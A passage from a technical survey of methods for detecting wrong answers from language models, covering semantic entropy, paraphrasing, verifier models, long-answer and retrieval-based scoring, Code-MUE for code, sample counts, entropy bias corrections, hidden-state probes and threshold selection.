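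The comparison favours perturbation because it relies on graded training examples, access to the model's internals and a competing answer to test against, none of which semantic entropy needs. The trained classifier also lost much of its advantage on a new task. Its AUROC on DROP was 0.709 when Tong and colleagues trained it on TriviaQA, against 0.919 when they trained it on DROP itself.

Rewording the whole question needs no access to the model's internals. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used paraphrases, different instructions and several sampling settings to find out which wrong answers persist. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions.

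They use "confabulation" for an error that no version of the question corrects, and "semantic illusion" for one that at least one version corrects. This largely reverses the meaning that Farquhar and colleagues gave the first word, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The two definitions agree in one case, when the model gives a different wrong answer each time:

| Behaviour of a wrong answer | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
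|---|---|---|
| Alternates with the right answer when only the seed changes | confabulation | semantic illusion |
| Changes each time but is never right | confabulation | confabulation |
| Same in every sample, but right after rewording | not a confabulation | semantic illusion |
| Same in every sample and under every wording | not a confabulation | confabulation |

With about ten paraphrases per question, 62% of the wrong answers became right under at least one paraphrase, 36% stayed wrong with no uncertainty expressed, and in the remaining 2% the model was never right but expressed uncertainty at least once. Rewording can therefore expose many errors, but the 62% includes some answers that would have varied with the seed anyway, so it does not measure how many consistent errors rewording reveals.

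Taking a vote across paraphrases doesn't usually select the right answer either, so paraphrasing is more useful for revealing a model's uncertainty than for choosing an answer. Among the errors that rewording could correct, the median question got a right answer from only 17% of its 30 paraphrases with Gemma and 13% with Llama.

When Kim and colleagues told the model it could say "I don't know", only 4% of wrong answers remained persistent and confident. In another 32%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty under at least one version. The study's seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the persistent, confident errors on average, compared with 36% of the errors that rewording could correct. Miss rates differed greatly between detectors, so that average is a rough guide.

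### A second model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Llama is much larger and probably answered more of the questions correctly, so the errors of two equally capable models might overlap more. Models trained on similar text could also learn the same misconceptions from it.

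To use this difference, they gave the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's hidden states. They then took a weighted average of that probe's score and the score from a probe on the first model. Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on the other dataset, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

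Larger verifiers helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised it to 0.836 with a Qwen model and 0.845 with a Llama model. Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879, and Qwen2.5-72B raised it to 0.869. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting ignored the original probe. Much of the gain from a large verifier may therefore come from its greater knowledge rather than from combining two models.

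The method needs open models and graded answers. Tan and colleagues did not report the simpler black-box check of asking both models the question and comparing their answers.

### External evidence

A reliable document can contradict an answer even when the model repeats that answer in every sample. Tong and colleagues tested MiniCheck, which judges whether a text supports a claim, on ScientistQA. After the model had answered, they gave MiniCheck the scientists' full profiles. A version that compared the two candidates had an AUROC of 0.987, while keyword perturbation had 0.794 on the same questions.

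This is close to a best case, since the profiles contain the facts needed to answer the questions. The same version reached 0.823 on TriviaQA but only 0.526 on DROP and 0.506 on GSM8K. Checking a calculation requires redoing it, and a supporting text may not contain the result.

Correcting a persistent error is harder than detecting it. In tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that supplied external knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, while the other methods corrected almost none. The researchers suggest that the added text often lacked the fact the model was missing.

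## Long answers, retrieved documents and code

Most of the experiments so far used answers of a few words or a single sentence. Chatbots also write answers several paragraphs long, answers based on retrieved documents, and code. Agreement between samples is harder to measure or interpret for these outputs.

### Why comparing whole answers fails

Suppose a model writes two short biographies of the same politician. Both give York as her birthplace. The first has her entering parliament in 1955 and the second in 1958, and only the second mentions a law degree. The biographies agree only in part, so neither "same" nor "different" describes the pair accurately.

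The strict test for semantic entropy puts two texts in the same cluster only if each implies the other. If each of ten biographies contains some detail that the others leave out, all ten go into separate clusters. Discrete semantic entropy is then ln 10, or about 2.30, which is the highest possible value for ten samples, even if every detail is true.

Graded similarities can fail in the opposite direction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Luq* that the older methods give unexpectedly high similarities to all pairs of long answers. Either way, many questions get similar scores, which makes them hard to rank. A score for the whole answer also doesn't show the reader which claims to check.

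### Turning claims into questions

One possible fix is to regenerate a single sentence several times from the preceding text. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentences often covered a different subject, such as the person's family instead of their profession. The samples varied because the model could present the facts in many orders, even when its uncertainty about them was low.

Their method for biographies works backwards from the claims:

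1. An LLM splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, an LLM writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. Its prompt includes the text written so far.
4. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's score.

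Including the original claim helps catch questions that the model has interpreted differently from their meaning in the original context. In step 3, however, the model's input includes its own earlier text, so a mistake near the start can still influence every new answer.

Suppose the claim is that the politician studied law at Leeds. When asked what she studied, the model answers "law" three times, so the entropy is 0. When asked where she studied, it answers "Leeds", "Durham" and "Hull". The original claim counts as another answer for Leeds, which gives Leeds two answers and the others one each, so the entropy is 1.04. The claim's average entropy is 0.52 if three of the six questions are about the university, but 0.17 if only one is. An invented detail can therefore go unnoticed when most of the questions are about the true part of the claim. Farquhar and colleagues call question writing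 the main source of errors in their procedure.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage. The biographies averaged 442 characters and contained 150 claims, and the researchers marked 45 of these as false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and a larger area under the rejection-accuracy curve than two alternatives. One asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), listed the new answers, asked ten times whether the original was true, and counted the "yes" replies. But once the program had discarded the most uncertain 20% of claims, P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest.

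The test is too small to distinguish methods with similar scores. With 45 false and 105 true claims, an AUROC of around 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because claims about the same person are not independent. Farquhar and colleagues also could not include ordinary entropy or a trained probe, because they did not have access to GPT-4's token probabilities and hidden states.

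### Sentence support across samples

LUQ, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs no questions. The program samples several long answers and splits each one into sentences. An entailment model then compares each sentence $s$ with every other answer $r'$ in full, and the program computes how well that answer supports the sentence:

$$P(s, r') = \frac{p_{\text{entail}}}{p_{\text{entail}} + p_{\text{contra}}}$$

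Averaging over the sentences of an answer $r_i$ gives its similarity to $r'$, written $S(r_i, r')$. The program then averages over the $n$ other answers to get a confidence, and over all $n + 1$ answers to get the question's uncertainty:

$$C(x, r_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r' \neq r_i} S(r_i, r'), \qquad U_{\text{LUQ}}(x) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_i \bigl(1 - C(x, r_i)\bigr)$$

The formula ignores the "neutral" label. In the earlier example of two compatible facts about the plague of Athens, the classifier assigned 0.02 to entailment, 0.95 to neutral and 0.03 to contradiction, which gives a LUQ support score of 0.40. A fact that another answer leaves out therefore counts as partly supported. The amount of support depends on two small and probably noisy numbers.

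LUQ has two variants. LUQ-Atomic uses ChatGPT to break each answer into single facts and checks those instead of sentences. LUQ-Pair compares each sentence with the individual sentences of the other answer and keeps the best match, because entailment models work better on short texts.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on biographies averaging more than 200 words. They graded the texts with FActScore, which estimates the share of a text's facts that are correct. On 50 passages, its grades correlated with human grades at 0.88. The next table shows the correlation between each uncertainty score and factual accuracy, where −1 would be ideal. SelfCheckNLI is a version of SelfCheckGPT that checks an answer's sentences for contradictions with the other samples.

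| Model | Semantic entropy | Eigenvalue | Degree | Eccentricity | SelfCheckNLI | LUQ | LUQ-Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | −0.37 | −0.04 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.60 | −0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | – | −0.73 | −0.64 | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.87 |
| Yi 34B Chat | −0.56 | −0.49 | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.70 | −0.74 | −0.80 |
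| Tulu 2 70B | −0.51 | −0.50 | −0.53 | −0.02 | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.84 |
| Vicuna 33B | −0.59 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.19 | −0.67 | −0.72 | −0.76 |

LUQ did better than all the older scores, but its lead over SelfCheckNLI was at most 0.07. Most of the improvement over the graph-based scores therefore seems to come from checking one sentence at a time, which SelfCheckNLI already did. Comparing whole answers sometimes worked too. For Yi, BERTScore similarity between whole answers had a correlation of −0.70, much stronger than that of the eigenvalue score. LUQ-Atomic had the strongest correlations, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the comparison may favour it because LUQ-Atomic and FActScore both use ChatGPT to split text into facts.

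When GPT-3.5 declined the 15% of requests with the highest LUQ scores, the average accuracy of its biographies rose from 68.3% to 75.0%. Zhang and colleagues also used LUQ to choose between models, taking the answer from the least uncertain one. Choosing among GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Yi gave 76.6% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for GPT-4 alone, with refusals counted as zero. GPT-4 refused about 13% of requests, and each refusal received the maximum uncertainty, so some of the gain came from letting another model answer those requests.

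### Claims and responses as a graph

*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) scores each claim separately, whereas LUQ produces one score per question. The method builds a graph whose nodes are responses and claims. An LLM splits several sampled responses into claims and merges the lists, adding a claim only if no earlier one implies it. It then draws an edge between each response and the claims that response implies.

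The simplest score for a claim is its degree, the number of responses that support it. Jiang and colleagues also tried other measures of centrality, or how well connected a node is, and closeness worked best. In a connected graph with node set $V$, closeness is the inverse of a node's average distance to the others, counted in edges:

$$C(v) = \frac{|V| - 1}{\sum_{u} d(v, u)}$$

Suppose that three biographies of the politician contain these claims:

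| Claim | Responses that support it | Share of responses | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in York | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Studied law | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Had two children | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Played the cello | 3 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The last two claims have equal degree because only one response supports each. Closeness ranks the claim about children above the claim about the cello because response 1, which contains the former, has more in common with the other responses. This ranking makes sense if a response that agrees with others on some facts is also more reliable on the facts that only it contains.

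Claims in longer responses can also get higher closeness scores. If response 1 made one more claim that no other response supported, the closeness of "had two children" would rise to 0.41 and that of "played the cello" would fall to 0.33, even though support for both claims would be unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of long answers, using GPT-4 among other models. Closeness improved the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of how well a score separates true from false claims, by a relative 6.8% on average over the baselines. They also used the scores to rewrite answers, discarding the worst-scoring claims and having an LLM combine the rest into a new text. This raised factual accuracy by 2–4% compared with existing methods. It also produced 70% more true claims at a setting where 95% of the claims were true, partly because it could use claims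 from every sample.

The later paper *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the main approaches, including LUQ and its variants, the claim graph, and the method that turns claims into questions. Its data included a new set of 400 questions on science and geography. Averaging the probability that each sampled response implies a claim did as well as or better than the more complex claim-level scores, which casts doubt on the need for a more elaborate graph measure.

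This average is a graded version of the claim's degree. It requires splitting only the answer under review into claims, whereas the graph also needs claims from the samples. For a fact that another response leaves out, this method gives a support close to 0, whereas LUQ's formula might give 0.40. Bouchard and colleagues also found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, and that discarding uncertain claims was highly effective at making long answers more accurate. These two findings agree with the earlier studies, but their first finding suggests that the advantage of closeness depends on the data or the set-up.

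### Retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches for documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model's answers depend on both its training and the documents. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) list five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when a document is added, assuming that the document is correct and does not contradict itself.

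Their example is a question about the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford. If the model gives that answer both before and after reading a document that confirms it, uncertainty should fall. If it answers "Wembley Stadium" both times although the document contradicts this, uncertainty should rise. Uncertainty should also fall when the document changes a wrong answer into a right one, and rise when it changes a right answer into a wrong one. An irrelevant document that leaves the answer unchanged should make little difference to uncertainty.

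Soudani and colleagues tested two older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B v0.3, on 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and computed semantic entropy with the 2023 formula. The table shows Llama 2's average scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with and without an added document. Contriever, a common search model, supplied the documents for the first four rows, and the researchers chose irrelevant ones for the last.

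| Situation | Score should | Eigenvalue | Degree | Eccentricity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | fall | 2.03 → 1.14 | 0.23 → 0.04 | 0.43 → 0.09 | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| Same answer, wrong | rise | 2.09 → 1.27 | 0.23 → 0.07 | 0.48 → 0.15 | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| Wrong answer becomes right | fall | 4.73 → 1.11 | 0.59 → 0.04 | 0.82 → 0.08 | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| Right answer becomes wrong | rise | 2.56 → 1.41 | 0.32 → 0.12 | 0.55 → 0.22 | 4.19 → 3.41 |
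| Same answer, irrelevant document | stay similar | 2.27 → 2.22 | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 3.90 → 4.32 |

All four scores fell in each of the first four rows, so they satisfied the two axioms that require a fall and violated the two that require a rise. With irrelevant documents, semantic entropy rose on all three datasets. The three graph-based scores rose on two of them but did not change significantly on PopQA.

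The last row covers only questions where the answer stayed the same. Over all PopQA questions, irrelevant documents lowered the average eigenvalue score from 4.25 to 2.28 for Llama 2 and from 4.18 to 1.08 for Mistral. Mistral's score was also 1.08 with relevant documents, so its samples agreed almost completely whether or not the document contained the answer. Given an irrelevant document, it may have copied the same wrong name each time or repeated the same refusal, but the averages do not show which.

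A misleading document can make the samples agree because they all use the same prompt. For example, a model without documents might split 3 to 2 between KRAS G12C and G12D as the target of sotorasib, which gives a discrete semantic entropy of 0.673. If the program then adds a document that wrongly names G12D, and the model copies it in all five samples, the entropy falls to 0. The samples differ only in the random seed, so sampling cannot detect the error or show what the model would have answered with a different document.

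The study gives only indirect evidence of this, because its axioms assume a correct document. However, the main test checked the answers against a reference but did not check the documents. Average scores also fell when a right answer became wrong, and some of those cases may involve documents that misled the model.

When the documents came from a search, the AUROC often fell along with the average score, though not when the researchers supplied a document they knew to be relevant. A lower AUROC means that the score is worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while a lower average would do no harm if the ranking held.

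To correct the scores, Soudani and colleagues multiply each one by a factor that depends on the document $c$ and on the model's answers without it ($r_1$) and with it ($r_2$):

$$U_{\text{new}} = \bigl(1.20 - 0.05\,E(r_1, r_2) - 0.05\,R(c, r_1) - 0.90\,R(c, r_2)\bigr) \times U$$

$E$ measures whether the two answers mean the same thing, and $R$ measures how well the document supports an answer. The best version computed $R$ with MiniCheck, the fact-checking model from the previous section. When the answer stays the same, the factor is 0.20 if the document fully supports it and 1.15 if the document gives it no support.

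With Llama 2 and Contriever, the correction raised the AUROC of the eigenvalue score from 0.64 to 0.74 on Natural Questions, from 0.70 to 0.78 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.72 on PopQA. The corrected scores still did not reliably satisfy the axioms. On Natural Questions, the eigenvalue score rose for only 24% of unchanged wrong answers, up from 13% before the correction.

Most of the factor's weight is on whether the document supports the new answer, so much of the gain may come from MiniCheck rather than from the samples. The degree and eccentricity scores are exactly 0 when all the samples match, and multiplying by the factor leaves them at 0. If a wrong document supports a wrong answer, the factor lowers the uncertainty further, so the correction is suitable only when the documents are trustworthy.

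### Running programs to compare them

For code, a program can run two samples to test whether they mean the same thing. In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) give the example of two functions, one that finds the largest number in a list and one that finds the smallest. The functions can differ only in whether they use ">" or "<", so measures of text similarity treat them as nearly the same. Two functions that look quite different can also return the same results.

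Code-MUE samples 100 programs for a task and runs them all on up to 20 inputs. Half of the inputs are boundary cases, such as zero or an empty list, and an LLM suggests typical inputs for the other half. No one needs to know the correct outputs. The similarity of two programs is the share of inputs on which they return the same value or stop with the same type of error:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}]$$

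Here $o_{i,k}$ is the result of program $i$ on input $k$. A program with a syntax error has zero similarity to every other program. Two programs that both time out on an input do not count as agreeing, because they may be slow for different reasons.

Code-MUE divides the table of similarities by the number of samples, $N$, computes the von Neumann entropy of the result, and divides that by $\ln N$ so that the score runs from 0 to 1. If every pair of programs agrees on all inputs or on none, the score is discrete semantic entropy divided by $\ln N$. For example, five programs that split into groups of three and two would score 0.673/1.609, or 0.42. Kernel language entropy also uses von Neumann entropy but applies a heat kernel first.

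The accuracy of this equivalence test depends on the inputs. Suppose the functions for the largest and smallest number run on the lists [], [5], [2, 9] and [4, 1]. If both stop with the same error on the empty list, their similarity is 0.5, because they also agree on [5] but differ on the other two. With only the first two inputs, it would be 1. In an experiment with 100 samples per task, increasing the number of inputs from 4 to 20 raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.782.

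Ren and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several open models of about 7 billion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the 100 programs passed all the benchmark's tests. The table gives the AUROC for separating unsolved from solved problems, averaged over the models. The two entropy baselines group programs by the similarity of their text or embeddings.

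| Benchmark and task | Code-MUE | Entropy from text | Entropy from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, completing functions | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| MBPP, writing short programs | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| CodeNet, translating programs | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| QuixBugs, fixing bugs | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Code-MUE had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark and tied for the highest in one. Its advantage was clearest on MBPP and CodeNet, and small on QuixBugs, which has only 40 problems. On MBPP and CodeNet, 6 of its 16 AUROC values are below 0.85, the lowest being 0.657, although Ren and colleagues write that it stayed above 0.85 on both.

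The label is also lenient, because a problem counts as solved even if 99 of the 100 programs fail. A user who receives one program would care more about whether that program works. Ren and colleagues report correlations of up to −0.99 between uncertainty and the programs' pass rate. If they measured that rate over the same samples, part of the correlation is unavoidable, because when 60% of the programs for a problem are correct, the other 40% must behave differently from them.

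None of the baselines ran the programs. The results therefore support comparing code by its behaviour, but do not show that von Neumann entropy is better than a simpler score computed from the same runs, such as average disagreement.

Running the code does not expose an error that all the samples share. One HumanEval problem is to return the even digits between two numbers, which can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. DeepSeek-Coder consistently wrote programs that returned all even integers in the range, including 10 and 12. The uncertainty score was 0.05 even though none of the programs was correct.

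The opposite mistake occurred on a problem about counting numbers that start or end with 1. The model's method was correct but checked every number in turn, so the programs ran out of time on large inputs. Code-MUE treated the programs as inconsistent with one another and gave a high score. Ren and colleagues defend this as a cautious choice, since a program that takes too long is of little use even if its logic is right.

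## Number of samples, cost and use in practice

Most experiments so far have used ten or twenty samples per question, which is affordable for a few thousand benchmark questions. The operator of a service that answers millions of questions has to decide how many samples to pay for and above what score to withhold an answer.

### The cost of one question

With ten samples and one low-temperature answer to show the user, the model writes eleven answers instead of one. The program then compares up to $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of the $m$ samples, each in both directions. For $m = 10$, that is up to 45 pairs and 90 runs of the entailment model. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, put the total computation at five to ten times that of an ordinary answer.

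Generating the answers takes longer than comparing them if the entailment model runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Kuhn and colleagues say that each of their comparisons took much less time than generating a single token with the main model. On a machine with eight GPUs, Lin and colleagues needed 2 to 11 seconds to generate 20 answers and about 0.8 seconds for all 380 runs of the entailment model.

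On a CPU, comparing the answers can take longer than generating them. The LLM experiments in *SENECA* took an estimated 30 to 35 GPU-hours, while clustering the answers took about three days on a CPU. The study covered five models and nearly 6,000 questions, so clustering took about nine seconds per model for each question.

Checking long answers takes much more computation. In the biography method of Farquhar and colleagues, the model answers six questions three times each for every claim. GPT-4's biographies contained about seven claims each, so checking one biography took nearly 130 extra answers, not counting the calls used to split the text and write the questions.

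The samples do not depend on one another, so a program can generate them at the same time. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computation.

### How many samples are enough

Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often sufficient. Semantic entropy's advantage over ordinary entropy grew with the number of samples, which they attribute to its better handling of duplicate answers.

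Lin and colleagues reported results for 3, 5, 10 and 20 samples. The table shows AUROCs for LLaMA at a temperature of 0.5. The degree score here is the confidence in each individual answer, with entailment as the similarity measure.

| Samples | TriviaQA, degree | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | CoQA, degree | CoQA, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.875 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| 5 | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.758 | 0.738 |
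| 10 | 0.878 | 0.884 | 0.776 | 0.740 |
| 20 | 0.892 | 0.886 | 0.782 | 0.741 |

Both scores were already useful with three samples. With more samples, semantic entropy barely improved, while the degree score kept improving and overtook it. This is probably because this version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities, which indicate how likely an answer is even if it appears only once. The degree score can only estimate this from how often similar answers recur.

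A user without token probabilities therefore has more to gain from extra samples. This was clearest for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where the AUROC of the eigenvalue score rose from 0.664 with three samples to 0.718 with ten and 0.737 with twenty. GPT-3.5 answered about 88% of these questions correctly, and its samples probably agreed most of the time, so finding a differing answer took more samples. Recent models also tend to give the same answer across samples, so the older finding that three samples are useful may not hold for them.

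### Temperature

Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 gave the highest AUROC on TriviaQA, for both semantic entropy and ordinary entropy. They point out that earlier work had tested ordinary entropy at a temperature of 1, which made it look weaker than it was.

The results of Lin and colleagues suggest that the best temperature also depends on the score and the model. With 20 samples per question on TriviaQA, they found:

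| Model and temperature | Average accuracy of samples | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 1.0 | 61.2% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA, 0.5 | 74.4% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| OPT, 1.0 | 25.8% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| OPT, 0.5 | 40.7% | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improved the performance of semantic entropy with LLaMA but not with OPT. It reduced the AUROC of the degree score for both models, because at the higher temperature more of the samples are isolated mistakes, which a score for individual answers can easily identify.

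These AUROCs are calculated as if the user might see any of the samples as the answer. If the displayed answer comes from a separate low-temperature run, as in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, inaccurate samples do not make that answer worse.

The program can also use the samples to choose a better answer. When Lin and colleagues picked the answer with the highest degree confidence from LLaMA's 20 samples at temperature 1, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 61.2% to 75.8%, slightly above the average accuracy at temperature 0.5. The same procedure raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 87.4% to 88.4%, so a stronger model may gain little from it.

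### Why few samples underestimate entropy

Suppose that a model gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Five samples all miss the rarer meaning with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. The program then sees complete agreement and computes an entropy of 0, although the true value is 0.325. Some sets of five samples contain the rarer meaning too often and give an entropy that is too high, but not often enough to make up for the zeros:

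| Samples | Chance of missing the rarer meaning | Average discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.30 |

The estimate is too low on average even when the samples include every meaning. If two meanings are equally likely, the true entropy is 0.693, the highest possible value for two outcomes. Chance can make the samples split unevenly between the two meanings, which can only lower the estimate.

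McCabe and colleagues confirmed the bias on five open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy is unknown, so as a reference they used an estimate from 100 samples that weights clusters by token probabilities. With ten samples, the discrete score's error was largest on BioASQ, whose questions have up to 15 reference answers each. Part of the error may come from the difference in weighting rather than the bias, because the discrete score weights clusters by counts.

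The bias lowers scores more for questions whose answers could have many different meanings, so it can change how questions rank. Ten samples cannot give an entropy above 2.30, so two questions with very different numbers of plausible answers can both score close to the maximum. The bias also makes scores from different numbers of samples hard to compare.

### Correcting for unseen meanings

A small sample of answers can miss some possible meanings, just as a small catch of insects will miss some of the species in a habitat. A classic solution is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of species that appear exactly once. If ten answers are grouped by meaning into sets of 7, 1, 1 and 1, three meanings appear only once, so the estimated total probability of the unseen meanings is 3/10. The estimate fails if all ten answers differ in meaning, because it then gives unseen meanings a total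 probability of 1.

McCabe and colleagues combine this idea with the eigenvalue score. They estimate the total number of meanings both ways and take the larger result, or the eigenvalue score alone if every answer is different. They then adjust the entropy for the meanings that the samples probably missed. With ten samples, their method reduced the mean squared error against the reference in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA and from 1.68 to 0.80 on BioASQ.

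*SENECA*, by two of the same researchers, estimates the unseen probability differently. A meaning with probability $p$ is missing from $m$ samples with probability $(1-p)^m$, so the expected unseen probability is the sum of $p(1-p)^m$ over all meanings. The program does not know these probabilities, but it can express them in terms of the unseen probability $u$. It multiplies each observed share $q_i$ by $1-u$ and divides $u$ equally among an estimated number $v$ of unseen meanings. It then looks for the value of $u$ that satisfies

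$$u = (1-u)\sum_i q_i\bigl(1-(1-u)q_i\bigr)^m + u\Bigl(1-\frac{u}{v}\Bigr)^m$$

With the reduced shares $p_i = (1-u)q_i$, the corrected entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i \frac{p_i \ln p_i}{1-(1-p_i)^m}$$

The denominator is the chance that at least one of the $m$ samples has meaning $i$. A meaning with a 50% chance of appearing therefore counts double, to account for similarly rare meanings that did not appear.

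For the 7, 1, 1 and 1 split, suppose the program estimates that there are two unseen meanings. Solving the equation gives $u$ = 0.175, well below the Good–Turing estimate of 0.3. The share of each of the three rare meanings then falls to 0.083, and the correction raises the entropy from 0.94 to 1.39.

In simulations with ten samples, the correction worked best when there were many more possible labels than samples. The table shows the root-mean-square error for two of the eight kinds of distribution. In the uneven distribution, a few labels are common and the rest are increasingly rare.

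| Distribution | Possible labels | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels equally likely | 2 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| All labels equally likely | 20 to 50 | 1.39 | 0.49 |
| Uneven | 2 to 10 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Uneven | 20 to 50 | 1.10 | 0.60 |

Short factual questions are probably closer to the cases with 2 to 10 labels, where the gain was smaller. When OPT answered TriviaQA questions wrongly, for example, its ten samples had fewer than four distinct meanings on average.

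The gain in detecting wrong answers was smaller still. *SENECA* tested five models with up to 32 billion parameters on six datasets. The new correction and four older ones all had a slightly higher combined AUROC than standard semantic entropy, but they differed from one another by less than 0.001. The eigenvalue score and the earlier correction by McCabe and colleagues took the top two places overall, and a version of the new correction that takes its number of meanings from the eigenvalue score came third.

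One reason is that a more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily rank the questions better. The correction also leaves the score at 0 when all the samples agree, so it cannot distinguish a model that would always give the same answer from one whose rarer answers did not appear in the samples. Its main practical advantage is that it needs no additional samples.

### Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states

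Kossen and colleagues use repeated sampling only to train their semantic entropy probe. The probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's hidden state whether sampling would produce high or low semantic entropy.

To train a probe, the program generates one answer to each training question by always choosing the most probable token, and saves the hidden state. It then draws ten more answers at temperature 1 and computes their discrete semantic entropy. A threshold divides the entropies into high and low so that the values in each group are as close as possible to the group's average. For example, the threshold for entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8 falls between 0.3 and 1.5. Logistic regression then learns to predict the group from the hidden state.

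The procedure needs no reference answers, so the training questions can be unlabelled. Training requires ten samples per question, and the probe later saves ten samples on every question it handles. It has therefore saved as many samples as training used once it has handled as many questions as it was trained on.

The probe can use the hidden state at the end of the answer or at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. At the end of the answer, the AUROC for predicting whether entropy was high or low was between 0.7 and 0.95 in the later layers, depending on the model and dataset. Results at the end of the question were slightly worse, but a system could use that version to refuse a question without generating an answer.

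A probe might learn to recognise kinds of question rather than uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues suspect this happened on BioASQ, where many questions need a yes-or-no answer, which allows few different meanings. To test for this, they gave Llama 2 7B the supporting passages for TriviaQA, which the probe had not seen in training. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy also fell even though the questions were the same, so it had learned more than the type of question.

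The researchers then compared these probes with accuracy probes, which learn from graded answers, as did the probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested. The two did about equally well on the kind of questions they were trained on. On unfamiliar datasets, the semantic entropy probes had a higher AUROC for detecting wrong answers, by 0.02 to 0.11 depending on the model and answer length. This may be because accuracy probes learn patterns specific to their training questions.

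The probes performed worse than sampling-based semantic entropy. Charts in *Semantic Entropy Probes* show that the size of the gap varies between models and datasets. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which uses the probes to check answers based on retrieved documents, cites earlier work for a precision loss of about 10%.

A probe also needs access to hidden states, so it cannot be used with most commercial models. Because it learns to predict disagreement between samples, it should tend to give low scores to errors that the model would repeat in every sample. An accuracy probe can learn from graded examples of such errors.

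### Choosing a threshold

Using any of these scores requires choosing a threshold above which answers are rejected. The usual method is to collect questions like those the system will face, grade the model's answers and calculate how accurate the remaining answers would be at each possible threshold. In the six invented results from the first section, a threshold of 0.25 keeps two answers, both right, and a threshold of 0.7 keeps four, of which three are right.

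A real test needs many more answers. If 90 of the 100 answers below a threshold are right, the standard error is three percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. Choosing the threshold that looks best on the same data also makes the estimated accuracy too high, so the threshold should be checked on a separate set of graded answers.

Tied scores further limit the choice of threshold. Suppose all ten samples agree on 60% of questions. Those questions all have a discrete semantic entropy of 0, so no threshold can separate them. The system can reject at most the other 40% by score, even if its operator needs the remaining answers to be more accurate.

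A threshold may also fail when the questions become harder. Suppose that 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong answers score above it:

| Model's accuracy on the questions | Share of questions answered | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 50% | 65% | 69% |

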